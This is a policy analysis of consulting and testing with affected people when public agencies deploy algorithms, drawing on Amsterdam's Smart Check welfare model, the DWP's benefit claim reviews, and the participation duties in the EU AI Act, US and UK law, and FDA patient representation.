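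Outreach workers and charities helped recruit the homeless participants, and the researchers explained that they were independent of the county. They met participants one at a time and shared the others' comments anonymously, so a homeless person could disagree with a county worker without having to do it in person. Sessions averaged 108 minutes, and participants received $60 for each.

Participants objected to the predictions themselves. One county worker pointed out that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold, while someone who stops going may have moved into a tent and become sicker. A formerly homeless man had left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times for drugs. People like him may avoid hospitals, and their records would then make them look healthier than they are. He also thought the algorithm prioritised people who cause problems for others over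 those who suffer quietly. Participants disagreed about whether the algorithm should take race into account.

These objections are specific enough to check. For people with few hospital records, for example, an analyst could compare the scores with what outreach workers know about their health. The interviews alone do not show how often the scores were wrong. Recruiting through outreach workers and charities also makes it harder to reach people who avoid all services. As one medical outreach worker said, "You should be worried about who's not in the waiting room." These people have the thinnest records.

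County workers told the researchers that many of their colleagues doubted whether people without technical training could say anything useful about the algorithm. The county had held a few information sessions before introducing it, but workers and charities recalled no follow-up. The algorithm had been in use for more than two years when the researchers brought in their comic strips.

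## Claimants' advice and live pilots in welfare: Amsterdam and Britain

Amsterdam asked benefit recipients about its welfare algorithm more than a year before using it on live applications, and they advised the city to stop. The city changed some details and carried on. It tested the model on past applications, corrected a bias it found, ran a live pilot and then abandoned the project. Officials also gave journalists the code and aggregated results, so outsiders can compare what could be learned from the claimants, the statistical tests and the pilot.

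### What Smart Check was meant to do

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

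Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. One internal document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. An unnoticed mistake in an application can later become a debt, so better checks could help claimants too.

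Lighthouse Reports published a technical analysis of the model, an explainable boosting machine. This type of model lets staff see how much each piece of information raises or lowers a score. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender and nationality and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

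The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so the model could pick up caseworkers' prejudices. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such a high share of suspicious cases can easily flag too many ordinary applicants.

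### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In late 2021 the Smart Check team told the council what the model was for, which data it used and how it would change caseworkers' work. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

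After two more meetings the members still opposed the experiment. In March 2022 they wrote that it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam lists their three concerns. They considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth and some other variables as signs of fraud. They objected that the city was using citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control. They also thought there were too few irregularities to justify the intrusion on privacy.

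The Council based the last of these arguments on an estimate that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Out of 1,000 applicants, the city would score about 970 who had committed no fraud to help find about 30 who had. The model was also meant to flag honest mistakes, so the 3% understates how many applications it could usefully identify. But a higher figure would not settle whether the city should score everyone, because that depends on how much intrusion is justified to make payments correct.

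The team dropped age and other variables it had planned to use. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council stopped taking part.

### Two ways to count wrongful flags

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared groups by their false positive share:

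false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group.

The false positive rate divides the same number by only the people with nothing to investigate.

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
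| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the model wrongly flagged 137 Dutch and 177 non-Dutch people, a difference of about 29%. But the figures imply that about 530 of the Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 403 of the non-Dutch. Dividing the wrong flags by these numbers gives a false positive rate that is 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants. The last row shows a difference in the opposite direction, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

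All four rows depend on the investigators' judgement of who deserved investigation. If they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the true number of non-Dutch people with nothing to investigate was higher than 403, and the model wrongly flagged more of them than the table shows.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because officials need to check only the people the model flags. They would also have to find out how many of the people the model cleared had nothing to investigate if they used the false positive rate.

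However, equal shares do not give honest applicants in both groups an equal chance of avoiding investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 137 ÷ 403, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Someone who has filled in her form correctly would probably care more about the false positive rate, because it is her chance of being investigated anyway. Data scientists can explain the difference between the two measures, but they have no special authority to decide which burden is fairer, so claimants could reasonably help choose.

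By the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model did not use nationality or gender, so removing sensitive variables had not prevented these disparities.

The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which few agencies do before introducing an algorithm. (Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.) The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

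### Reweighting the data

The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to applicants with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link the model could learn between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and the need for an investigation.

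On the city's chosen measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the difference in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Parents who cared for children full-time were already more likely than others to receive a wrongful flag, and that gap widened too. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, narrowing a gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The city corrected only for nationality, and a spokesperson later said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

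Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such groups soon become too small for reliable statistics, so reweighting could not rule out this kind of unfairness.

The city of Amsterdam was more optimistic. It stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

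### A pilot with two sets of results

In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. A flag could now lead to a real investigation, although an employee first checked whether the application deserved one and another made the final decision on the benefit. The city and the journalists describe the pilot quite differently:

| | City's project page | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
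| Dates | April to August | June to August |
| Performance | Apparently better than the old method | Hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating |
| Needless flags | Fewer false positives | More investigations, and too many people wrongly flagged |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch |

If investigations rose and about the same proportion found nothing, the number of people investigated needlessly must also have risen. The city may have meant that the proportion fell, which was one of the pilot's stated goals. For example, an office might go from 100 investigations, of which 50 find nothing, to 130, of which 62 find nothing. The proportion would fall from 50% to 48%, but 12 more people would be investigated needlessly.

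The journalists' account is better supported. They worked from tables of the pilot's outcomes and published their method, while the project page gives no figures for its claim. However, the city ran the calculations for them because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Comparisons with the old method are also shaky. According to Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months. Pulitzer Center's article instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If the technical analysis is right, both sides had to compare the pilot with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

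Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often than men, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. A statistician could therefore observe the disparity and still call the evidence inconclusive.

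It is unclear why the bias changed direction. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from the applicants the team had used to adjust the model. Lighthouse Reports suspects that investigations rose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, which the city could have fixed by raising it.

The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months to improve the model, although he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not meet its condition of preventing unintended discrimination with certainty. That condition in effect decided whether the model could be released. The city council later agreed with Groot Wassink's decision. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

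Applications then went back to the caseworkers, who had been biased against the same two groups as the model in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept. His objection was reasonable, because cancelling the model did not make the existing process fairer. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but postponed it several times.

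### What the claimants, the statistics and the pilot added

The claimants asked whether the city should score every applicant at all. The data team was unlikely to answer this with a bias test, since running one takes the model's purpose for granted. The claimants also saw, from the list of variables alone, that year of birth was questionable. Van der Vliet said possible discrimination was one reason for their opposition, but they could not have known which groups the model would treat worse, or by how much.

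Those figures came from the statistical tests, which also showed that the caseworkers were biased. This gave the city a more realistic standard than a perfectly fair process. Van der Vliet was not surprised and said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. With the figures, the city could measure the problem and try to correct it.

In the pilot, the reweighted model did not work as well on new applications as it had on old ones. The city could have learned most of this without risking anyone's benefits. If it had run the model on new applications without acting on its scores, the extra flags would have been obvious within weeks. Experts could then have rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants, as they had in the first test. The city needed a live pilot only to see how staff responded to the scores.

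De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. A mistake by such a model would be much less harmful, since it might only result in an unnecessary letter. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to concentrate on the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients face. Officials could not have learned from a test of Smart Check that claimants wanted the money spent on something else.

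### Was the advice real influence?

The Participation Council had some influence on the project. The city's team explained the model to its members in detail, gave them time to deliberate and changed the variables in response. According to the project's own account, citizen participation played a "crucial role", and the decision to end the project reflected concerns the Council had raised.

The first of these claims is fair about the variables, but the second is much less convincing. Groot Wassink ended the project after the pilot had failed to show that the model was free of discrimination. If the pilot had shown this, the city would probably have continued, even though the Council would have considered scoring everyone just as disproportionate. The claimants influenced which data the model used, but apparently not whether the city used it on people.

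De Koning said in his defence that the whole Council was never going to support Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. That fear was reasonable after the childcare benefits affair. If the city believed that no evidence could change the members' minds, it should have told them at the start that it wanted their advice only on the details, so that they could decide whether giving it was worth their time.

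Elected representatives were better placed than the 15 advisers to settle the disagreement, because taxpayers also have an interest in correct payments and other claimants may have welcomed a system that promised fewer needless investigations. But city council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote.

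Smart Check shows how partial influence can have an effect similar to participation washing, though it was not a clear case of it. When an agency acts on claimants' smaller suggestions, it can present a project they oppose as one they improved. Amsterdam's project page discloses the Council's advice to stop, but the city's entry in the algorithm register lists the model's expected advantages and omits that advice.

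### Britain's test on existing claims

The model DWP was testing in November 2026 helps pick existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, IBTimes UK reported. In these reviews, officials check whether someone is receiving the right amount, and can find an underpayment, an overpayment or fraud, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. DWP began the programme in 2022, reviewed around 25,000 claims in the first year, and has now reviewed more than a million.

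There is a good argument for choosing more accurately which claims to review. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), only 20% of the claims that the department reviewed in 2024 to 2025 were incorrect. At that rate, finding 200 incorrect claims takes 1,000 reviews, 800 of them of correct claims. If a model raised the rate to 40%, the department could find the same 200 with 500 reviews and spare 500 people with correct claims a review.

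Claimants benefit in this way only if the department carries out fewer reviews. It seems more likely to carry out just as many and recover more money, since it expects the programme to stop £13.6 billion in incorrect payments by 2030. Amsterdam had also promised fewer investigations.

Ministers' answers to Parliament give only a partial picture of how the department uses models. In April 2024 a minister said that it used "advanced analytics" to find patterns in claims for review staff and other teams to look at (UK Parliament). In its October 2026 answer, the department denied using AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, but also listed the reviews among its measures against fraud (UK Parliament). Both answers can be true, because a model could select the people whom officials review, and the officials could then suspect fraud, without the model referring anyone to a fraud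 investigator.

General assurances about bias have also proved unreliable. The department said, in an answer from before the summer of 2024 reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that its checks had found no areas of concern in any of the machine-learning models it was asked about. A parliamentary committee nevertheless concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. In July 2025, the department published a fairness assessment showing that the advances model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

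The department kept using the advances model because it was about three times as good at identifying fraud risk as random selection. Comparing a model with a random group is good practice, and Amsterdam would have learned more from its pilot if it had reserved some applications for caseworkers to screen. But the comparison shows only that the model is better than chance, not whether the benefit justifies the disparities. The direct benefit was modest. According to a letter quoted by Civil Service World, the model saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department says its wider improvements prevented much more fraud indirectly.

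Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* also reports disparities in other DWP pilot tools by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. The campaign group opposes these systems, but its claim about the advances model fits the department's own results.

It is harder to tell whom the department consulted. In the answer from before the summer of 2024, it listed its safeguards as data protection and equality assessments, work with legal colleagues, and final decisions by caseworkers, but did not mention claimants. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, found that the department tests new ideas before expanding them but applies good practice inconsistently. The department may have privately consulted claimants about the new model, but the public record contains nothing like the Participation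 Council's letter.

The department could easily find out what claimants think. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a Targeted Case Review and concluded that there were significant questions about how the process could remain fair. They studied the reviews and not the model, but the two are closely linked because the harm a wrongful flag does depends largely on how quick and polite the review is.

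### What a pilot can cost a claimant

Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) shows how much harm a review can do to a claimant. It reports the case of Jane (not her real name), a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. The department knew that she had a history of suicidal thoughts, and learned that she had attempted suicide because of a review that began in 2024. It started another less than three months after that one ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six months. It apologised, but restarted the review in March 2026 and opened another in November. Jane says that when she called the helpline, a member of staff asked what she was moaning about, since she was getting free money.

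Nothing indicates that a model selected her claim, and one case does not show how common such treatment is. The first review also found that she owed nearly £2,000, so the review wasn't baseless. But an independent examiner later found that the department had given her wrong advice about her service charges and ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team. The department accepted the findings and apologised for her distress.

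Researchers normally ask for people's consent before including them in an experiment that might harm them. This would hardly work for a fraud check, because people with something to hide could refuse, as could honest people who dread a review. Researchers would then learn little about either group.

Officials can argue that a pilot needs no consent because the department would review claims with or without a model. This is reasonable if the pilot replaces other reviews and staff treat everyone the same way. The argument fails if the model causes additional reviews, as it apparently did in Amsterdam, because some people then undergo an investigation they would otherwise have avoided, for an experiment that mainly benefits others.

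A silent test avoids this problem, so an agency should first use one to learn all it can about errors and disparities. In a live pilot, it could then limit how many people are at risk, decide in advance which results would make it stop, and quickly repair any harm from wrongful flags. Amsterdam limited its pilot to a few months and stopped when it couldn't rule out discrimination, which was much better than the Robodebt officials' decision to expand after a bad result.

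DWP could also exclude people for whom a review is known to be dangerous. This would protect someone like Jane during the pilot, but the department would learn nothing about how the model handles claims like hers, and might include people like her at full launch without having tested the model on them. DWP could instead score their claims without acting on the results and ask some of them, through an independent organisation, what the selection process should take into account. Jane could have told the designers to check when the last review ended and whether the claimant had asked for the welfare team, both of which should already have been in the department's records.

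## What laws and official rules now require

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because the model failed a condition the city had set. An agency that only wants to comply with the law can often do much less, because rules that mention vulnerable people vary widely in what they require.

Most of the law requires officials only to consider vulnerable people, which is the weakest of four possible duties. At the benefits office whose claim system rejects anyone without a utility bill, officials can meet a duty to consider claimants with no fixed address by thinking about them at their desks. A duty to consult requires officials to ask those claimants or their representatives for their views. A duty to test with them requires the office to let them try the system or examine its results. A duty to act on what they say requires the office to change, delay or cancel the system in response, or at least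 explain why it will not.

### Risk management and impact assessments in the EU

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. A city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both a provider and a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before release, against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. They must also "give consideration" to whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". Article 9 does not specify who should take part in the tests, so a provider could consider these groups in an internal meeting.

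Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. These include a badly chosen threshold, but probably not an understaffed helpline or the Amsterdam claimants' objection to scoring every applicant. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the people exposed to it have no say in deciding whether it is.

Article 10 also requires test data to be sufficiently representative, where relevant, of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This could help with a problem like the Home Office's visa photographs, although British departments are outside the Act. But a provider can meet the duty by using people's records without speaking to them.

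Some deployers must also assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what they must describe, including the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. The deployer sends the results to the national regulator, called the market surveillance authority, but does not need its approval to launch.

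Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult anyone in those groups. Recital 96, which accompanies the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, says deployers "could involve" the groups' representatives, but recitals only explain a law and create no duties of their own. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory process for these assessments to fill the gap.

European data protection law has a somewhat stronger rule. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". European data protection authorities advise organisations to record their reasons if they decide not to ask, or if they go ahead against the views they receive. Britain kept Article 35 when it left the EU.

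Since July 2026, deployers have been able to reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental-rights assessment. The reused parts could include claimants' views or an explanation of why no one asked for them.

Individual countries may be able to demand more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities can examine a system more rigorously before they use it. The Act fully harmonises the obligations on providers, which leaves countries much less room to add their own. On this reading, a country could require its benefits agencies to consult claimants but would find it hard to require the same of the companies that sell those agencies software.

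### Consent to real-world tests

The Act gives people the most control when a provider tests a system on them in real conditions. *Article 61* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to give them clear and understandable information, then obtain their freely given consent. *Article 60* (Mishcon de Reya) lists the other conditions for tests outside official sandboxes, the testing schemes that regulators supervise. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. A test can last six months and may be extended by six more.

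The provider must also submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. An overworked regulator could therefore let a risky test go ahead without reading the plan.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate protection for participants who are vulnerable "due to their age or disability". It does not mention poverty, homelessness or insecure legal status. Asylum seekers have a further disadvantage, because providers register tests of migration and asylum systems in a non-public part of the EU database, where a charity could not look them up.

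Law enforcement tests do not require consent if asking for it would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards. The Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, so a city's routine welfare checks probably do not qualify. Even if they did, a test could not lead to a harmful investigation. Amsterdam would therefore have trouble repeating its 2023 pilot under Article 60 unless each applicant agreed to take part.

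### The new European dates

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month before that date. Articles 9, 10 and 27 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits, asylum and credit scoring. The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

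In general, the duties will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Lawmakers said the delay was partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

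The amendment did not postpone the consent rules for real-world tests, which have applied since 2 August 2026. An agency that wants to try a new benefits model on real applicants now needs a plan, approval and consent. If it skips the trial and puts the model into full use before December 2027, it appears to have until August 2030 to meet the high-risk duties. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but agencies have an incentive to skip the trial because the more cautious route involves more work under the AI Act.

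The amendment also makes bias testing easier. Organisations may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to find and correct bias if other data will not do and they follow strict safeguards. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The amendment extends the permission to deployers but does not require them to look for bias.

### American rules for federal agencies

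The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for AI in federal agencies. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, came closer than the EU Act to requiring participation. For AI that affected people's rights, agencies had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and use what they learned in their decisions. The memorandum suggested usability tests as one method. If agencies concluded from the feedback that a system would do more harm than good, they were not supposed to use it.

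The 2024 memorandum also addressed a problem that both Amsterdam and DWP faced, that an agency cannot reasonably ask people it suspects of fraud how to detect them. OMB suggested consulting a representative group instead.

OMB replaced these rules in April 2025 with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use and prepare plans to reduce risks, based on the real-world outcomes they expect. If a vendor will not reveal its model or data, the agency has to test in another way, for example by querying the system and examining the answers.

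The new memorandum still requires an impact assessment that covers civil rights. But OMB dropped the specific duty to consult underserved communities, and agencies now need to seek feedback from "end users and the public" only where appropriate. An agency using a fraud score could interview its own caseworkers and invite comments on a website without hearing from anyone whose payment the score might delay.

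M-25-21 also allows agencies to exempt pilots from its minimum practices if the pilots are small, short and centrally tracked. Agencies should still follow the practices where feasible and let people opt in or out where possible. People in an American pilot can therefore have less protection than people subject to the finished system, whereas the EU adds protection during testing. Neither memorandum directly binds the state agencies that decide most claims for food assistance.

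### British equality law and government standards

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This public-sector equality duty applies to everything they do, including their use of AI, and they must consider equality before making a decision.

The Court of Appeal showed in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) that the public sector equality duty can require testing. The police had used facial recognition in public places without ever checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier considered its training data commercially confidential. The court accepted that the supplier might have good reasons for this, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves about bias. It ruled that they had broken the law by failing to do so, although it did not find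 that the software was in fact biased.

The duty gives low-power people only limited protection. Race, disability and age are protected characteristics, but poverty and homelessness are not. For immigration functions, the part about advancing equality of opportunity does not cover age, nationality or ethnic origin, the characteristics that matter most in facial age estimation. The Home Office must still have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination. A department that has properly considered the evidence can still go ahead.

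British courts are stricter when officials consult the public, whether by choice or because the law requires it. Officials must consult while plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond properly, and conscientiously take the answers into account. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled against a London council that had asked poorer residents about cuts to council tax support without mentioning the alternatives it had rejected. Under these rules, an agency that consults claimants must consider their advice but does not have to follow it.

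The government's Service Standard comes closest to requiring tests with affected people. Teams that build public-facing services for central government must do research with a broad range of users, including disabled people and people who lack internet access or confidence online. Assessors check the work at set stages and can tell a team to fix problems before it moves on, so the standard can hold back a release. But it is designed for services that people use, so a team would ask claimants to test the online form for an advance, but probably not the risk score behind it.

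Central government departments must also publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. DWP's public description of its advances model is one of these records. The records help outsiders ask better questions, but a department can complete one without speaking to a claimant.

### A stronger duty in Dutch welfare law

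Article 47 of the Dutch Participation Act, which governs social assistance, requires municipalities to make rules for involving benefit recipients or their representatives. Recipients must be able to give early advice on proposed policies, whether or not the municipality asks for it. The municipality must also give them information and support, meet them regularly and let them put subjects on the agenda.

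Amsterdam's Participation Council is a body of this kind, which helps explain why it could advise the city to stop Smart Check. The duty covers welfare policy in general, so a municipality might argue that a new risk model is a technical matter outside its scope. The duty also gives recipients no veto.

The table compares these rules, including the American one that OMB replaced.

| Rule | Consider | Consult | Test with | Act on what people say |
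|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes | Optional | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Yes, for age and disability | No | No, but tests need consent | Only refusal or withdrawal |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes | Where appropriate | No | Guidance: record reasons for disagreeing |
| US memorandum, 2024 (replaced) | Yes | Yes | Suggested | Use feedback in decisions |
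| US memorandum, 2025 | Civil rights in general | Where appropriate | Optional | Where appropriate |
| British equality duty | Yes, for protected characteristics | Sometimes | No | No |
| British Service Standard | Yes | Through research | Yes, with users | Fix problems to pass |
| Dutch Participation Act | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Rules for medical devices are stricter about testing with users, but they do not necessarily cover the patient.

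### Do organisations comply?

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the evidence comes from practice under older, weaker rules. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 433 AI systems in Dutch central government. Organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5% of the 433 were in the public algorithm register. Agencies that skipped an internal risk assessment are unlikely to have organised tests with claimants.

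British departments were also slow to publish their transparency records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 in January 2025, almost a year after the government made them mandatory for departments. DWP's fairness assessment of the advances model disclosed unfavourable results, but only after the model was in use.

Courts can enforce these duties, but usually late and after someone brings a claim. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible benefit and tax fraud. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. In Britain, the disability campaigner Ellen Clifford won a case in January 2025, not involving AI, over the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on tighter work capability assessments. The High Court found the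 consultation unfair because the department had presented the plan as a way to help people into work without properly explaining that many would lose money.

### When protection keeps people out

Rules that protect vulnerable participants can give developers a reason not to recruit them. A company testing a medical chatbot on real patients in Europe has to explain the test to every patient and obtain their consent. For patients who speak little of the local language, it also needs translations and interpreters. For children or people with dementia, it must arrange further protection and perhaps involve a legal representative. The company can avoid most of this by recruiting healthy, fluent adults, since Article 60 does not require a varied group. The test will then be safer for participants but less informative about the patients most likely to struggle with the chatbot.

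Leaving a group out of testing has already proved a mistake in medicine. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from most early drug trials, to protect unborn children after disasters such as thalidomide. As a result, doctors knew less about how drugs affect women. In 1993 the FDA reversed the policy, and Congress required publicly funded clinical research to include women and minorities.

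The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, tells researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them. Researchers should include people in particularly vulnerable situations only if a less vulnerable group could not take part instead, or if excluding them would make existing disparities worse. Those who take part should get support suited to their situation. By this reasoning, a company should not test a general spelling feature on asylum seekers when anyone could try it, but it should include them in a test of an asylum chatbot.

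American rules for federally funded research similarly require ethics boards to add safeguards when participants may be open to pressure, and give economically and educationally disadvantaged people as examples. If a study exposes children in state care to more than minimal risk with no prospect of benefit to them, each child must have an advocate with no ties to the researchers or to the organisation acting as guardian. An advocate like this could help an unaccompanied child in a trial of age-estimation software.

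But the same rules exempt many federal projects that study or improve public benefit programmes. The agency must list such a project on a public website before the project starts, but does not need an ethics board's approval. A benefits pilot can therefore get less ethical scrutiny than a university study of the same claimants, even though the pilot is more likely to affect their income.

The EU's consent rules for real-world tests do not cover laboratories or simulated environments, so developers can include vulnerable people in many tests without meeting those rules. For example, an office needs no approval under Article 60 to let a claimant try a benefits form with an invented claim on a separate copy of its website. The office still has to protect her data and explain the session properly.

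## Ways to make such testing standard practice

Few rules require organisations to test AI systems with the people they affect, but regulators and researchers have worked out several ways to make such testing routine. Medicine has the longest experience with one of them.

### Patients at the Food and Drug Administration

During the AIDS epidemic, patients disputed how researchers designed drug trials, and in 1988 the FDA began consulting them through its Office of AIDS Coordination. It later gave patients seats on its advisory committees, groups of outside experts that discuss new drugs in public and vote on the agency's questions. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) dates the first appointments to 1991, while *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026)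 gives 1993. The Patient Representative Program, which Congress wrote into law in 2012, now has more than 200 representatives.

The FDA finds candidates through open applications, patient organisations and its own staff. They need no scientific training, but they must be adult US citizens who have had the disease or been the main carer for someone with it. They must also know the main treatments and be able to speak for others in public. The agency trains those it selects, pays for their time and travel, and sends them the papers two to three weeks before a meeting. According to the FDA, they vote on drugs but not on devices such as pulse oximeters. Some serve a four-year term without the agency ever calling on them.

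An old FDA brochure says a representative might ask, for example, whether the fatigue a drug causes would limit its usefulness to patients. A claimant could similarly ask whether a three-week wait would limit the usefulness of an accurate fraud check.

Representatives become temporary government employees and must declare financial interests such as shares in a drug company. These rules miss less direct influence through advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group took money from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The study did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote. A software company could create similar ties by funding a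 claimants' charity.

It is hard to tell how much the patients influence decisions. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA's later action matched the committee's recommendation in 85% of 88 cases. However, the typical committee had 15 voting members, and the study did not separate patients from other temporary members.

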